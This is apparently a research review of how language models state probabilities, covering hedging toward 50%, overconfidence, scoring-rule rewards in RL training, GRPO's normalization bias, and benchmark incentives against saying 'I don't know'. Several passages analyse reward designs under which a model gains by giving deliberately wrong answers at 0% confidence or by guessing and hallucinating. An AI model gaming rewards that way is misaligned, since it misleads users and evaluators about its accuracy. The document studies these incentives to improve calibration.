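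With a = √3, the Brier score fell from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This is good evidence that the uncorrected forecasts were too cautious, because extremizing worsens the score of forecasts that are not. For example, moving a forecast from 60% to 67% improves the expected score only if such events happen more than about 63% of the time, the midpoint. The supervisor may account for some of the gain, since 0.1076 is also the score of the complete system. But a version of the correction applied directly to the ten forecasts, without the supervisor, scored 0.1085. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%.

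Alur and colleagues' result shows that o3 hedges around the middle, but not whether it states exactly 50% too often. Their correction, Platt scaling with a single constant, leaves a forecast of 50% unchanged even when the event warrants 85%, and they don't report how often o3 states 50%.

### What averaging does to a forecast

Suppose three forecasters start with even odds on an event, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that makes "yes" three times as likely as "no". Each should say 75%, so their average is also 75%. Someone who knew all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to 27 to 1 and say 96%. The average is therefore far too cautious, even though each forecaster is right given what they know. Extremizing with a = 3 would correct it exactly.

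If all three had found the same piece of evidence, 75% would be right without any extremizing. The best constant therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. The ten agents in the AIA Forecaster search separately and may find different articles, so their average probably needs some extremizing even if no single agent hedges. Halawi and colleagues also averaged six forecasts after discarding outliers.

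Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to the median forecast of about eight superforecasters per question. It worked best with a = 1.72, almost exactly the value they used for their own system. Superforecasters have not been through RLHF, so an improvement from extremizing is not a sign of preference training.

The AIA Forecaster's best value of 2.27 is higher than √3, which may mean the model hedges more. Ten copies of o3 share the same training and probably have more knowledge in common than eight people do, so averaging alone should create less need for extremizing. But the evidence for a value above √3 is weak, because fitting the constant to the benchmark improved the Brier score only from 0.1076 to 0.1071.

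The next step would be to fit the constant to single forecasts. If the best value for one o3 agent were close to 1, averaging would explain the hedging, whereas a value well above 1 would mean that the model's individual forecasts are already too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues report that a single forecast scored 0.1182, but not whether extremizing would improve that score.

### Some forecasters are too extreme

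A forecaster whose only error is hedging toward 50% can't have an expected Brier score worse than 0.25. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and the expected score improves as the forecast moves from 50% toward the warranted probability. So when a model scores much worse than 0.25 over many questions, its forecasts must often be too extreme or on the wrong side of 50%.

Several models have scored worse than 0.25, the Brier score for always forecasting 50%. Without news articles, most of the 14 instruction-tuned models that Halawi and colleagues tested scored around 0.25 or worse, and Llama 2 13B scored 0.268 when it reasoned before answering. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.361 on 64 Kalshi-style market questions when Alur and colleagues turned off its search, compared with 0.100 with search. Extremizing does not explain the 0.361, because applying a = √3 to calibrated forecasts still leaves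 the expected score at or below 0.25. With only 64 markets, bad luck may have contributed, but the system can evidently be overconfident when it lacks recent information.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found overconfidence in every model it tested on 300 Kalshi questions, with calibration errors from 0.120 to 0.395. About 40% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always said 40% would get a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than that. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning did worst, and its reported skill score implies a Brier score of about 0.43.

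*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to a system of several agents. On one dataset, the best fit multiplied the log-odds by 0.562 and then subtracted 0.508. The subtraction by itself lowers every forecast. Together, the two steps turn a stated 85% into about 61%, almost the reverse of Alur and colleagues' example, and a stated 50% into 38%. The system was overconfident mainly when it predicted that events would happen.

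A model's lean toward 50% also depends on the kind of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that one system was overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. ForecastBench includes both sources, so a single constant fitted to the whole benchmark depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model.

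Some apparent hedging may be a lean towards "yes". Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked twelve chatbots 31 questions from a forecasting tournament. The chatbots' average forecast was significantly above 50%, although the questions resolved "yes" and "no" about equally often. If a model adds 10 percentage points to every forecast, it looks cautious when it gives 20% instead of 10% and overconfident when it gives 90% instead of 80%. A lean towards "yes" could help explain why Halawi and colleagues' system rarely gave low probabilities, but it cannot explain why events to which the system gave high probabilities also happened more often than it predicted.

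### Predicting whether cancer trials will finish

An average forecast is poor evidence of hedging, as a comparison of four recent models shows. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) gave the models the designs of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials and asked for the probability, as a whole number from 0 to 100, that each trial would be completed. The actual completion rate was 75.4%.

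| Model | Average forecast | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 0.223 | 0.148 |

All four averages are too low and therefore too close to 50%. But DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, so its average looks cautious even though almost none of its forecasts were. Forecasting 75.4% for every trial would have scored 0.185, considerably better than DeepSeek did.

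DeepSeek's answers also varied between runs. When Fezzi repeated the question six times for each of 150 trials, 21% of DeepSeek's forecasts jumped between 0 and 100. Averaging such runs can produce a number near 50% even if the model never gives one. Averaging would be a sensible correction for DeepSeek, but someone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the model hedges.

The other three models may have hedged, or they may instead have been pessimistic about clinical trials. Platt scaling improved their scores, but the version Fezzi used can shift all forecasts up or down as well as stretch them. Fezzi doesn't report how much of the improvement came from each adjustment.

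Memory also complicates these results, because many of the "forecasts" concerned trials the models had seen in training. Claude gave the correct eight-digit registration number for 69% of the trials when shown only the design. All four models also tended to recall completed trials as stopped. Among the trials recalled as stopped, 53% of DeepSeek's and 30% of Claude's had been completed. These errors could lower the average forecast even if the models had no tendency to hedge.

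### One model before and after training

Testing whether RLHF causes hedging would require giving a model the same yes-or-no forecasting questions before and after preference training. None of the studies that attribute hedging to RLHF or safety training does this. Alur and colleagues tested finished models and cite a general survey of RLHF to support the link. They add that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging, which suggests the tendency is ingrained but doesn't show which training stage produced it.

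Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) make the closest comparison in *Is Capability a Liability?* They gave base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 the early part of simulated epidemics, as unlabelled numbers, and asked for a range of possible future values. In the simulations, cases grew exponentially until a public health intervention brought them down. The researchers scored the forecasts with a measure equivalent to the Brier score added up over every possible threshold.

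Post-training made the epidemic forecasts worse, increasing the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. It had no comparable effect on series that grew in a straight line and did not crash. General caution should have made the models less likely to predict continued exponential growth, so this result does not support the idea that post-training makes models hedge.

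This evidence is only indirect, however. Continuing a series of numbers differs from judging whether a bill will pass, and Merrill and colleagues note that their comparison combines RLHF with the rest of post-training. The other stages may matter more, since *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration while RLHF afterwards changed it little, though it did not test forecasts. Training details can also affect how extreme forecasts are, even when no human preferences are involved. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), one algorithm produced a forecaster that put 39.3% of its predictions within 10 points of 0% or 100%. With a modified version of the algorithm, the share was only 7.9%.

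A model's written doubts are not a reliable guide to its numbers either. In the swimming example, o3 mentioned small risks and lowered its forecast. But Merrill and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the hyperinflation of the 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices and still followed the trend. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

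### Sure of an answer, cautious about an event

A model can be overconfident in its own answers and still hedge about events, because confidence in an answer and the probability of an event are different quantities. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that a perfect system could answer every mathematics problem with full confidence, but even a perfect forecaster would be unsure of random events. A model that learned to associate factual questions with certainty and questions about the future with doubt might overdo both. It could learn this from pretraining, since people write differently about facts and predictions, or from raters who prefer firm answers to factual questions and careful answers about the future. No one has directly tested either possibility.

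Another explanation is that models become overconfident when they have to choose the answer themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models give higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own, though their study did not involve forecasts. The overconfident forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied fits this explanation, because it has to name an outcome itself before stating its confidence. Its overconfidence also shows that questions about the future don't always make models cautious.

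Choosing an answer can inflate confidence even if nothing in training rewards confidence. Suppose five candidates each have a 20% chance of winning an election, and a model estimates their chances at 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. If the model has to name a winner, it will pick the last candidate, whose chances it overestimates most, and state 30%. If a user instead picks a candidate at random and asks for that candidate's chances, the model's estimate will be right on average.

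Forecasting prompts might also contribute to hedging. Halawi and colleagues had their model list reasons why an event might or might not happen, consider how often similar events had happened, and check whether it was too confident. These steps could plausibly pull a forecast towards 50%. But when Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer before reasoning, it was about as confident as it was afterwards, so reasoning did not determine the level of confidence, at least in that model.

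Asking about the same events in both forms would help separate these explanations. For the election, an evaluator could ask one copy of a model who will win and how sure it is, and ask other copies for each candidate's chances in turn. If only the confidence in the named winner is too high, choosing an answer causes the inflation. Repeating the test on versions saved before and after preference training would show whether that training widens the difference, and whether it moves the individual forecasts towards 50%.

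## Does scoring stated probabilities against outcomes keep 50% available?

A developer can try to correct a model's overly bold or cautious probabilities, whatever the cause, by scoring each one during training against what turned out to be true. This doesn't require judging which numbers people like, as repairing a reward model does, and it changes what the model writes, which correcting finished forecasts does not. Under a proper scoring rule, when the chances are even, reporting 50% earns a higher reward on average than reporting any other number. Experiments show that such rewards can restore moderate confidence. But 50% earns only slightly more than 60% in that case, and one step in a popular training algorithm can remove the difference.

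### A reward for the answer and the number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. For each question, the model reasons, answers, discusses what might be wrong with its answer, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first part is the usual reward for being right, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

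p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model scores highest when it states its confidence honestly. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for being right is essential. With the Brier score alone, honest confidence in an answer that has probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is lowest when p is 50%. A model could avoid that loss by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tested the Brier score alone on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model's accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions. The researchers also tried adding different penalties to the reward for being right. The table shows the results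 on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, from which they had removed two passages at random.

| Reward | When a deliberately wrong answer earns more | Accuracy: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and Brier score (RLCR) | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and doubled Brier score | Best answer less than 50% likely to be right | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
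| Right answers and logarithmic penalty | Best answer less than 65% likely to be right | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

When a model's best answer has an even chance of being right, the reward in the bottom row averages −0.19 if the model gives that answer and honestly states 50%. It averages almost 0 if the model gives a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near 0%. The reward therefore favors the wrong answer over an honest 50%, even though its logarithmic penalty is a proper scoring rule.

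### Moderate confidence after RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the passages needed to answer each question, so the model often had to work with incomplete evidence. For comparison, they trained the same base model with a reward for right answers only. They tested both trained models on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

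| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only on right answers must have stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every HotpotQA question, since its accuracy and calibration error add up to 100%. This training used no human preferences, so raters' dislike of hedging can't have directly caused this overconfidence.

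The RLCR model often stated confidence in the middle of the scale. For a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy a, the Brier score equals a(1 − a) minus the variance of the stated confidence. Here a(1 − a) is 0.235 and the Brier score was 0.21, so the variance is about 0.025 and the standard deviation is roughly 16 percentage points around an average near 62%. This is good evidence that the model went back to stating moderate confidence. It doesn't show what the model would write for a balanced yes-or-no question, because few HotpotQA questions have only two possible answers.

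The reward improved calibration much more than the written discussion of uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model rewarded only for right answers to discuss its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the discussion.

MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an account from the researchers' own university, reports that RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90%, which fits the HotpotQA result. On the six unfamiliar sets, the error was 0.21, about half that of the model trained only on right answers but still large. The RLCR model's confidences in competing answers summed to about 1 on HotpotQA but to more than 1 on unfamiliar questions, so it was still too sure of answers that could not all be right.

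### How strongly does the reward favour 50%?

For an answer that is right half the time, the expected RLCR reward is 0.25 − (q − 0.5)², where q is the stated probability. The expected reward is highest when the model states 50%, but stating 60% lowers it by only 0.01.

| Stated confidence | Expected reward | Loss compared with 50% | Questions needed to detect the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | n/a |
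| 55% | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 1,600 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 400 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 16 |

The last column shows why small errors are hard to train away. Compared with 50%, stating 60% earns 0.09 more when the answer is right and 0.11 less when it is wrong. The average loss of 0.01 is only about a tenth the size of these differences. Training would need about 4/d² such questions for the average loss to be twice its standard error, where d is the stated probability's distance from 50%. Real training has other sources of noise, so these counts are underestimates.

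A few hundred balanced questions should therefore be plenty to discourage a habit of writing 90%, but a habit of writing 55% or 60% could easily survive. The problem is worse if the model rarely writes 50%, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model sometimes produces.

Under other smooth proper scoring rules, the expected score also changes little near the true probability. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* compares rewards that differ in how harshly they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. The one harshest on overconfidence gives q, the stated probability, for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If an answer has an even chance of being right, stating 90% instead of 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.40, compared with 0.16 under the Brier score. Stating 60% lowers it by 0.012,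 compared with 0.010.

In the experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more harshly generally produced less confident models, as the researchers had predicted. With the harshest reward, accuracy on the easy problems in one mathematics dataset was 33%, compared with 53% for a model trained only on right answers, although in theory this reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

### Rewards that don't favour 50%

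Some rewards meant to improve calibration never make 50% the best report. In an appendix to the study of sycophancy training, Sahoo proposes protecting calibration in RLHF with the penalty

r = −|q − c|

where q is the token probability of the option the model chooses. Sahoo did not test it. The penalty is smallest when q matches c exactly, which sounds right, but the model has to commit to q without knowing c. Its expected value is

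−p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = −p + (2p − 1)q

The expected penalty is linear in q, so, as with any absolute-error penalty, the best report is 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below it. When p is exactly 0.5, every report has the same expected penalty, so training on this penalty would not favor an honest 50% over any other report.

The same kind of fault appears in *SEVA* (2026), which describes an agent that checks whether sources support a claim. Its calibration reward is 0.15 times the stated confidence for a right answer and −0.10 times the stated confidence for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the agent states confidence q, the expected reward is (0.25p − 0.10)q, so stating full confidence is best whenever p is above 40%. For an answer with an even chance of being right, stating 100% earns 0.025 on average and stating 50% earns half as much. *SEVA* justifies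 the unequal weights by noting that confident errors are especially harmful in safety-critical work, but the weights encourage them.

*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) divides confidence scores at a threshold of 5. The calibration reward is positive for right answers with scores above 5 and for wrong answers with scores of 5 or below, and negative by the same amount otherwise. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, every score above 5 gets the same average reward, so the calibration term alone can't teach a model the difference between 6 and 10. At even odds, every score gets an average reward of zero. The full reward also includes a term based on how accurately the model answered each question beforehand.

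### How GRPO can undo a proper scoring rule

Even a proper scoring rule can fail if the training algorithm changes the rewards before using them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt.
2. A program gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each one.
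4. It divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. It makes responses with positive results, called advantages, more likely and responses with negative ones less likely.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that step 4 favours overconfident reports. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of the responses in a group state 60% while the other half state 90%. The better report is 60%, because it is closer to the truth. With the Brier score as the penalty, the responses that state 90% get these advantages:

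| | If the event happens (70%) | If it doesn't (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | +0.075 | −0.225 | −0.015 |
| With division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without division, the large loss when the event doesn't happen outweighs the smaller but more frequent gain when it does, so training correctly discourages stating 90%. Division makes the loss and the gain the same size, so only their frequency matters and training encourages stating 90%.

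In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the algorithm's objective for large groups. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as replacing each outcome's true probability with a distorted one. The distorted probability is the true probability divided by the standard deviation of rewards within a group when that outcome occurs, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

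For a yes-or-no event, this has a simple consequence. If a model's reports cluster closely around q, rewards vary in proportion to 1 − q when the event happens and in proportion to q when it doesn't. The distorted probability p̃ therefore satisfies

p̃ / (1 − p̃) = p / (1 − p) × q / (1 − q)

The target odds in training are the true odds multiplied by the odds the model already states. If an event has a 60% chance and the model correctly states 60%, the true and stated odds are both 1.5, so the target odds are 2.25, or a probability of 69%. Once the model states 69%, the target rises to 77%, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

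For an event with a true chance of 50%, the true odds are 1, so the target is whatever probability the model already states. Training therefore doesn't steadily move a model away from 50%, but it also doesn't move a model that states 70% back towards 50%. The division has removed the scoring rule's incentive to give the right answer in the cases that call for maximal uncertainty.

### What changes without the division

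Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated data. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, with a different probability of "yes" for each category, and trained a minimal model whose only output was a probability from 1% to 99%. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With ordinary GRPO, the model learned to state 99% for every category in which "yes" was more likely than "no", and 1% for the others. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, it learned the correct probabilities.

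They then trained Qwen3-4B, a real language model, on data from a large laboratory experiment to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in cells. They selected the data so that half the examples showed a strong effect, which makes 50% the right forecast for a model that knows nothing useful about the gene. For comparison, they used PPO and a third algorithm, RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation.

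| Algorithm | Simulated data: ECE | Accuracy | Gene experiment: ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |

Accuracy here means how often the outcome fell on the side of 50% that the model favoured. It was almost the same for all four methods, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the damage.

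Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the logarithmic reward, but their calculations showed the same bias with the Brier score. Ye and colleagues later trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, with each reward, both with and without the division. The model learned to search dated news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. Under either reward, the division made the forecasts' Brier and logarithmic scores steadily worse during training, while the model picked the right outcome about as often. The scores worsened mostly because calibration did, as the forecasts became too extreme. Ye and colleagues point out that with more than two outcomes, the division could also flatten the probabilities or move them from one outcome to another.

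Damani and colleagues left the division out of RLCR, so their results don't show how well the method would work with ordinary GRPO. A developer who copied only the reward formula might get a much more overconfident model.

### One model under five scoring rules

All strictly proper scoring rules have the same best report, but they differ in which errors they punish most. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether this matters in training. They took the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and trained five copies, each with a different rule as its reward:

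- the logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors most severely;
- the Brier score;
- the spherical score, another proper rule that changes smoothly across the scale;
- Beta(2,8), which gives most weight to errors at low probabilities;
- Beta(8,8), which gives most weight to errors near 50%.

The questions asked whether events in the news would happen within 7 to 90 days, and the model saw only articles published before the forecast date. The researchers used 7,076 questions for training and kept 965 for testing. They trained with a version of GRPO without the division and left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, because the penalty would have forced a compromise between giving honest probabilities and staying close to the old ones. They trained each copy for 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight forecasts per question. Each copy then forecast every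 test question five times.

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Average length of response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

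All five rewards improved the Brier score. For comparison, a forecaster who always gave a probability of 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would score 0.204.

Training moved the forecasts substantially towards low probabilities, and for most of the rules they matched the observed frequencies more closely than the original model's did. Since most events did not happen, this was largely a move away from 50%. The original model may have hedged towards 50% or leaned towards "yes", and a general downward shift would correct either fault. Turtel and colleagues estimated how much of each improvement came from less bias (a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall), better use of information, and less random variation. Reduced bias contributed the most for every rule, though only narrowly for Beta(8,8).

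Beta(8,8) had the highest calibration error of the five, even though it looks like the natural choice for protecting 50%. The way it distributes its penalties may explain this. The table shows its expected penalty for stating a probability 10 points too high, alongside the penalty under Beta(1,1), which is equivalent to the Brier score, on the same scale.

| True probability | Stated probability | Penalty under Beta(1,1) | Penalty under Beta(8,8) |
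|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.005 | 0.0137 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.005 | 0.0003 |

Beta(8,8) penalizes the error near 50% almost three times as heavily, but gives almost no penalty to the one at 10%. Many news events probably warranted low probabilities, and for those the rule provided very little training signal. The model's forecasts near 50% may still have been better than the others', but a single calibration error for the whole test can't show whether they were. Testing this would require balanced items.

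Chance could explain some of the differences, because Turtel and colleagues trained only one copy of the model per rule in the main comparison. When they repeated the training three times with the logarithmic score, the calibration error ranged from 0.031 to 0.063. With the Brier score, it ranged from 0.059 to 0.073. The logarithmic score had the lower average error, but in one run it did no better than the Brier score. Beta(8,8)'s error of 0.095 is above both ranges, though the researchers did not repeat that run.

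### Separate training for answers and confidence

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, so an unsuitable stated confidence can lower the reward for the good reasoning before it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. Its method, DCPO, trains the two tasks separately within one model. Sarfati and colleagues describe it as giving separate advantages to the reasoning tokens and the stated-confidence tokens. The paper reports much better calibration with no loss of reasoning ability.

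Separating the two tasks doesn't remove the need for a proper scoring rule. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, DCPO penalises the absolute difference between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, which is not proper. The smoothing could make this much less harmful. If the measure were the share of a model's attempts at a question that were correct, and 16 of 32 were, the best report would be 50%. But if the model gave the same answer all 32 times, the share would be 0 or 1, and the penalty would again favour extreme reports.

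A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate model to judge its answers. Damani and colleagues did this for the model they had trained only on right answers, training a second language model to predict whether each answer was correct, with either a logarithmic or a Brier penalty. They also trained a probe on the first model's activations. They did the same for models trained on mathematics problems.

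| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: ECE | Other tasks after HotpotQA training: ECE | Mathematics: ECE | Other tasks after mathematics training: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Second model, logarithmic penalty | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Second model, Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

RLCR did at least as well on calibration throughout, and it needs only one model. But in mathematics, the second model was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR matched that figure only when Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples of good uncertainty analysis. That step lowered accuracy on other tasks from 51% to 44%.

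*Know When You're Wrong* suggests a way to separate a model's confidence from its choice of answer without a second model. Developers could train the model to keep calibrated token probabilities and make it favour its best answer only when it is used, for example by lowering the sampling temperature. The model could then answer "yes" whenever it gave "yes" a 60% probability, and the 60% would still be available as a measure of its confidence. The paper leaves this idea for future work.

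### Would calibration survive preference training?

None of these experiments followed calibration training with preference training, so nobody has shown that the improvement would last in a finished chatbot. Sahoo's sycophancy experiment comes closest, but it started from a model without calibration training and did not measure stated confidence.

The effect of later preference training on calibrated numbers would probably depend on its prompts. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, Llama's confidence scores went to the top of the scale only when some of the training prompts requested a score. Preference training might therefore overwrite calibrated numbers quickly if it often involved stated confidence, but leave them mostly intact if it rarely did. A developer could reduce the risk by doing the calibration training last or by mixing the two, but would then have to check that the model was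 still good at conversation.

To test this, researchers could give one copy of an RLCR model ordinary preference training and another copy preference training that includes requests for confidence, then ask the original and both copies the same balanced yes-or-no questions. Using a separate model to judge the answers would avoid the problem, because preference training the chatbot would not change the judge. But the judge might need retraining as the chatbot's answers changed, and the chatbot could still sound certain when the judge reported 50%.

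### Does it carry over to conversation?

Calibration carries over to some new tasks. RLCR improved it on six unfamiliar sets of questions, and Ye and colleagues' forecaster also improved on a second forecasting benchmark. But like the training tasks, each of these had an answer or outcome that a program or another model could check. The prompts also told the models exactly where to state their confidence. Even a modest change in the prompt mattered. When the RLCR model skipped the discussion of uncertainty, its calibration error on unfamiliar sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26.

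Conversation is harder to score because a reply about a medical symptom or a career choice may contain a dozen claims, and often nobody records which turned out to be true. Sahoo acknowledges that a calibration penalty needs known answers, which open-ended text usually lacks, and suggests using the agreement among a model's own responses instead. This could teach models to be overconfident on evenly balanced questions. For the models that answered "heads" on every coin toss, a reward based on agreement would have favoured 100% confidence.

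RLCR also scores only the number in the confidence field. The reward is the same whether the answer opens with "I'm not sure, but" or states the claim flatly. A model could therefore learn to write 0.5 in that field and still give a confident-sounding answer to a user who didn't ask for a number.

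## Can models be trained to say "I don't know" when they should?

A model can also decline to answer. Unlike stating 50% confidence, abstaining withholds the model's best guess, and whether to abstain depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A model that is 90% sure two drugs are safe to take together can truthfully report that confidence whatever the stakes, but it may do better to decline if a mistake could kill someone. In a pub quiz, it should guess even when it is 10% sure. "I don't know" is therefore not a statement of maximal uncertainty, and a model that never abstains may still be able to state 50% confidence.

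### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains the shortage of "I don't know" without assuming that raters dislike it. Most language model tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention, so even a guess that is almost certainly wrong has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

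| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When instructed to always guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore came from declining to guess.

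Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while an answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but this doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and have no calibration error.

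Tests can affect models only through developers, who use the scores to choose data and training methods. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. The argument shows what would happen if developers pursued accuracy alone, but not how far they have done so.

Training experiments test the incentive directly, because the usual reward for checkable answers follows the same scoring rule as these tests. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models 1 point for each right answer to questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, and 0 for anything else. Before this training, when the prompt allowed abstention, Qwen2.5 7B declined 32.5% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B declined 6%. Afterwards, neither declined any. Both got more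 answers right, but Qwen's wrong answers also rose from 44.5% to 63%. The reward did not depend on raters' preferences, so a model can stop saying "I don't know" without their influence. If raters also mark down refusals, preference training could add to the effect.

### A penalty that depends on the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

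p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t, so the model should answer above the threshold and abstain below it. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint's figure of 2 is a misprint). A model that is 50% sure would earn 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average by answering, so it should abstain.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 50% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
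|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 | 0.5 |

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model gains nothing by abstaining on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, because guessing and abstaining both average zero. "I don't know" scores better than a guess only if the penalty is higher.

The question must include the confidence threshold for answering, because the seriousness of an error varies and a model can't be expected to match the evaluator's view of it without being told. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but that ranking is consistent with any threshold between 0 and 1.

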